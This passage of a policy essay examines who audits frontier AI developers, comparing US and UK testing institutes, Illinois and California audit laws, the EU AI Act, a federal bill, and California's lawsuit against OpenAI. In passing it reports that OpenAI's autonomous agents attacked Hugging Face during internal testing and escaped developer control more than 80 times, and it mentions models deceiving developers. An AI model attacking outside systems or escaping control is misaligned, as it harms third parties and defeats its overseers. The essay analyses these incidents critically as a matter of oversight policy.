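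The American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements. All five companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

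Testers without legal powers can still get a fault fixed. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A developer would lose far more by delaying a big release than by fixing such flaws, and neither institute can require a delay. The US government kept Mythos from foreign users for 18 days in June 2026, but CAISI's voluntary agreements gave it no power to do so.

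Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither has to please a developer to get paid, but both have to deal with politicians. According to Tom's Hardware, a previous director of CAISI, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. By November the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

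In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the United States had reviewed them. The institute would have little basis to object, since it has no legal right to the models. If the American review takes up most of the time before a release, British testers may get only a few days.

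Secrecy is another difficulty. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Testers have good reason to keep some questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them. But the public learns very little from hearing that a model has taken a test if they don't know what it covers or what counts as failing.

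### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois was the first American state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California and New York already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk from 1 January 2028. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These companies must also hire an outside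 auditor every year to check that they have complied.

Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. OpenAI has similar rules for its assessors, but the law wouldn't let it refuse an audit.

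The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may not see the evidence that worried the auditor most.

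The bigger limitation is that an Illinois auditor, like an auditor under the White House Accord, doesn't have to judge whether the company's rules are strict enough. Each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. SaferAI has given developers' published frameworks low scores, which suggests that a company could follow a weak framework fully and still get a clean audit.

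The Act makes a company's promises harder to break. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause even under this law, much as it did without one. But if it had left the pledge in its framework and carried on training when it had promised to pause, the attorney general could have sued.

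These penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules may well hurt it more than the fine.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the attack.

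The Act protects staff who assess risks if they tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a danger. It doesn't list outside auditors or evaluators among the people they can tell. So this part of the law might not protect an employee in the position of OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, who fell out with the company over contact with outsiders.

### California regulates auditors first

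California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire one. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors who have shown that they can assess the risks of an AI system. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest, poor cybersecurity or a misleading report. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary.

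Developers get much less from SB 813 than they would have under earlier drafts. In one version, certification by an approved body was a defence against a claim for injury or damage. In the next, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A developer can show the audit to a jury, and the victim's lawyers can presumably use a bad one against the developer.

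The second law, AB 1405, covers more auditors than the first but a narrower kind of work. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" audit must be registered with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits are those that assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An investigation of whether a model is scheming probably wouldn't count, unless a state law required controls against scheming.

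Registered auditors can't have a business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Accenture might fail that test because of its commercial partnership with Anthropic. Auditors also can't check their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. Someone who has worked for the company in the past 12 months can't audit the subject they were responsible for there.

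These rules close much of the gap on past jobs and job offers that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. But the legislature removed a provision that would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, so an auditor can now start discussing a job there within days of finishing a favourable report. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the new ones.

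AB 1405 also requires an auditor's report to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. If an auditor wrote that a developer had refused to share the records of a training run, the public might never find out.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models have to test them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 adds the expectation that outsiders do the testing, which the Act itself doesn't require. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,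 and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

Signatories should test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early enough and couldn't find anyone qualified. If they found no one, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

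Under the code, evaluators may need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, access to its written reasoning, and the ability to fine-tune it or look at its internal workings. They should also have enough time, and the code gives 20 business days as a guide for most tests. SecureBio's four days with Astra were well short of that, though other evaluators may have had longer. Developers shouldn't store or study the evaluators' questions without permission, because doing so would let them learn what the tests look for.

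Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access to the model, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model in Europe or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

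The Commission can appoint its own experts, and a company can't drop them for criticising it. In the American states, a developer always picks its own auditor. But the Commission hasn't publicly ordered a frontier model off the market, so nobody knows how quickly it would act or how a company would respond.

The Act also works best for models that companies offer to Europeans. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test in the United States, and the Commission's authority over a model that never reaches the European market is much less clear.

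### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would go further than Illinois. It reached the House on 23 July 2026, and its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments among the bill's requirements, which would vary with the size of the developer.

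The FRONTIER Act would require an outsider to judge whether a company's safety protocols can keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An Illinois auditor only has to check whether the company followed its protocols. A developer that follows weak protocols could therefore pass in Illinois but fail under the federal bill.

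Fathom (2026) explains that the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman runs, has promoted this model for years, so its criticism of the bill is more informative than its praise. It wants the government to be able to push companies to fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

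OpenAI hasn't endorsed the whole bill, but it supports the audit requirement. This was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. Its support is weak evidence about whether the audits would be strict, since a company might back a rule because it expects to pass easily, wants its rivals to face the same costs, or thinks the rule would make AI safer.

The FRONTIER Act isn't law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor, and the House doesn't appear to have voted on the Act since.

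### A lawsuit and two sets of subpoenas

Governments can also force companies to disclose information without a new AI law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November. The suit is based on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta's office says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

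The complaint contains a figure that none of the outside evaluators had published. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These weren't 80 cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. But METR and Redwood's public report in August was about a single attack, so its readers couldn't tell how often something similar had happened. OpenAI may have volunteered the figure, but Bonta's office had the power to demand more information and to put what it learned in a public court document.

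Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

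If a company's openness with evaluators helps a state to sue it, other companies may be less open. A law requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incidents would reduce this problem, because staying quiet would be an offence.

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that the agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September but hadn't said whether it had found any violations. About two weeks later, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency also plans to subpoena other organisations. If these include evaluators, it could obtain notes that a confidentiality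 agreement keeps from the public.

Unlike an evaluator, the agency doesn't need either company's permission to ask these questions. But its lawyers are looking for consumers who were deceived or harmed, and may have little interest in a dangerous training method that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Investigators also usually keep what they collect confidential unless a case goes to court, so the public may learn less from this inquiry than from METR's redacted reports.

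### How the six questions change

| | UK and US testers | Illinois | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsiders? | The developer agrees to let them in | The developer | The developer, from registered auditors for covered audits | The developer, but the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The developer, whatever the findings | The developer, whatever the findings | The developer, or the Commission for its own checks |
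| What can they see? | What the agreement allows | Whatever the audit reasonably needs | What the developer agrees to show | Versions with few safeguards, and source code if the Commission asks |
| What becomes public? | Some results | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing, necessarily | A summary, in some cases |
| Can they stop anything? | No | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
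| What if they disagree? | The developer can ignore them | The report records it, and the state can sue if the company broke the Act | The auditor records it in a report to the company | The Commission can require changes and impose fines |

The Illinois law changes little about who chooses and pays the auditor. Mainly, it requires developers to undergo an audit and bars them from hiding the auditor's conclusion, except where a redaction is justified. California has cleaner rules for auditors but lets developers decide whether to hire one. Only the EU has a public body that can overrule a company about a model.

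Even the Commission's power mostly applies once a model is on sale. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model, although losing control of a model during training can cause damage even if the model is never released.

### Slow laws and scarce auditors

People who distrust AI regulation often say that it can't keep up, and the American audit laws are a good example. The first compulsory audits in Illinois won't begin until 2028, and California's registry won't open until 2029. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, then between December 2026 and the start of the Illinois requirement the company could make progress that would previously have taken it more than two years.

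A law that is slow to start can still adapt quickly. Illinois requires developers to review their frameworks every year, and California's agency must revise its criteria as the technology changes. Neither legislature wrote a particular test into the law. Bonta also sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, under laws that don't mention AI agents. The delay matters most for harms that a court can't undo, where voluntary evaluators are doing work that legislators didn't provide for.

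The shortage of auditors is a bigger problem for the quality of audits than for their number. Freedman counts a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, but even if the Illinois law covered all nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, they would need only nine audits a year. An accounting firm could do some of these by hiring a few specialists, since the Act lets auditors contract for technical expertise.

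Strict conflict rules make the shortage worse. The people who best understand how a developer trains its models often worked there recently, and California would bar them from auditing that developer for a year. This trade-off seems fair, since they can audit a different developer in the meantime.

### Auditors whom companies choose and pay

Illinois lets companies pick and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat did before its experiment. The legal duty to be audited removes one source of pressure on auditors, because a company has to hire one, but the company can still look for a more lenient one.

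Illinois could fix this without a new way to raise money. The Act already charges large developers their proportionate share of the cost of running it. The legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state agency assign the auditors. California's agency will be able to remove bad auditors, but it will depend partly on people reporting misconduct, and a company that got a flattering audit is unlikely to complain.

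A related worry is who was behind the California laws. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, and the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. The early drafts would have given certified developers valuable protection in court. Somebody suspicious of the industry could reasonably see this as an attempt to gain protection from lawsuits through a certificate from a friendly auditor.

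The legislature took that protection out, which answers the worst version of the complaint. The remaining bill was easy to support because it obliges no developer to do anything, which gives the industry little reason to fight it. Seven senators had voted against the bill in January 2026, but none voted against the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The test of capture will come when the agency writes its criteria. Capture will be less likely if the safety experts and consumer groups it consults can publish their objections.

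### Washington's preference for self-policing

The Trump administration would rather have companies check themselves, as the White House Accord shows. The case for this is that developers know their own systems best, and that one national approach would be simpler than several sets of state rules, which could make companies spend money on paperwork. Self-policing can also start in weeks, while Illinois needs until 2028.

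But the nuclear industry's self-policing worked much better when a regulator backed it, and the Accord has no regulator. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in". He is partly wrong, because the companies did pause voluntarily in 2026, but they alone decided when to stop and restart.

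Congress could also weaken the state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes an earlier bill, the Great American AI Act, which would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers but frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. The FRONTIER Act is also meant to replace differing state rules with uniform standards.

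Whether that would be a loss depends on the federal standard. Illinois already lets a developer comply by following a federal law, as long as its requirements for audits and incident reports are about as strict or stricter. That is a sensible condition for any national law. If Congress cancelled the state audits and relied on the Accord, developers would again choose whether anyone checked their work. The European Commission would be the only one of these authorities able to order a frontier model off the market under rules written for AI.
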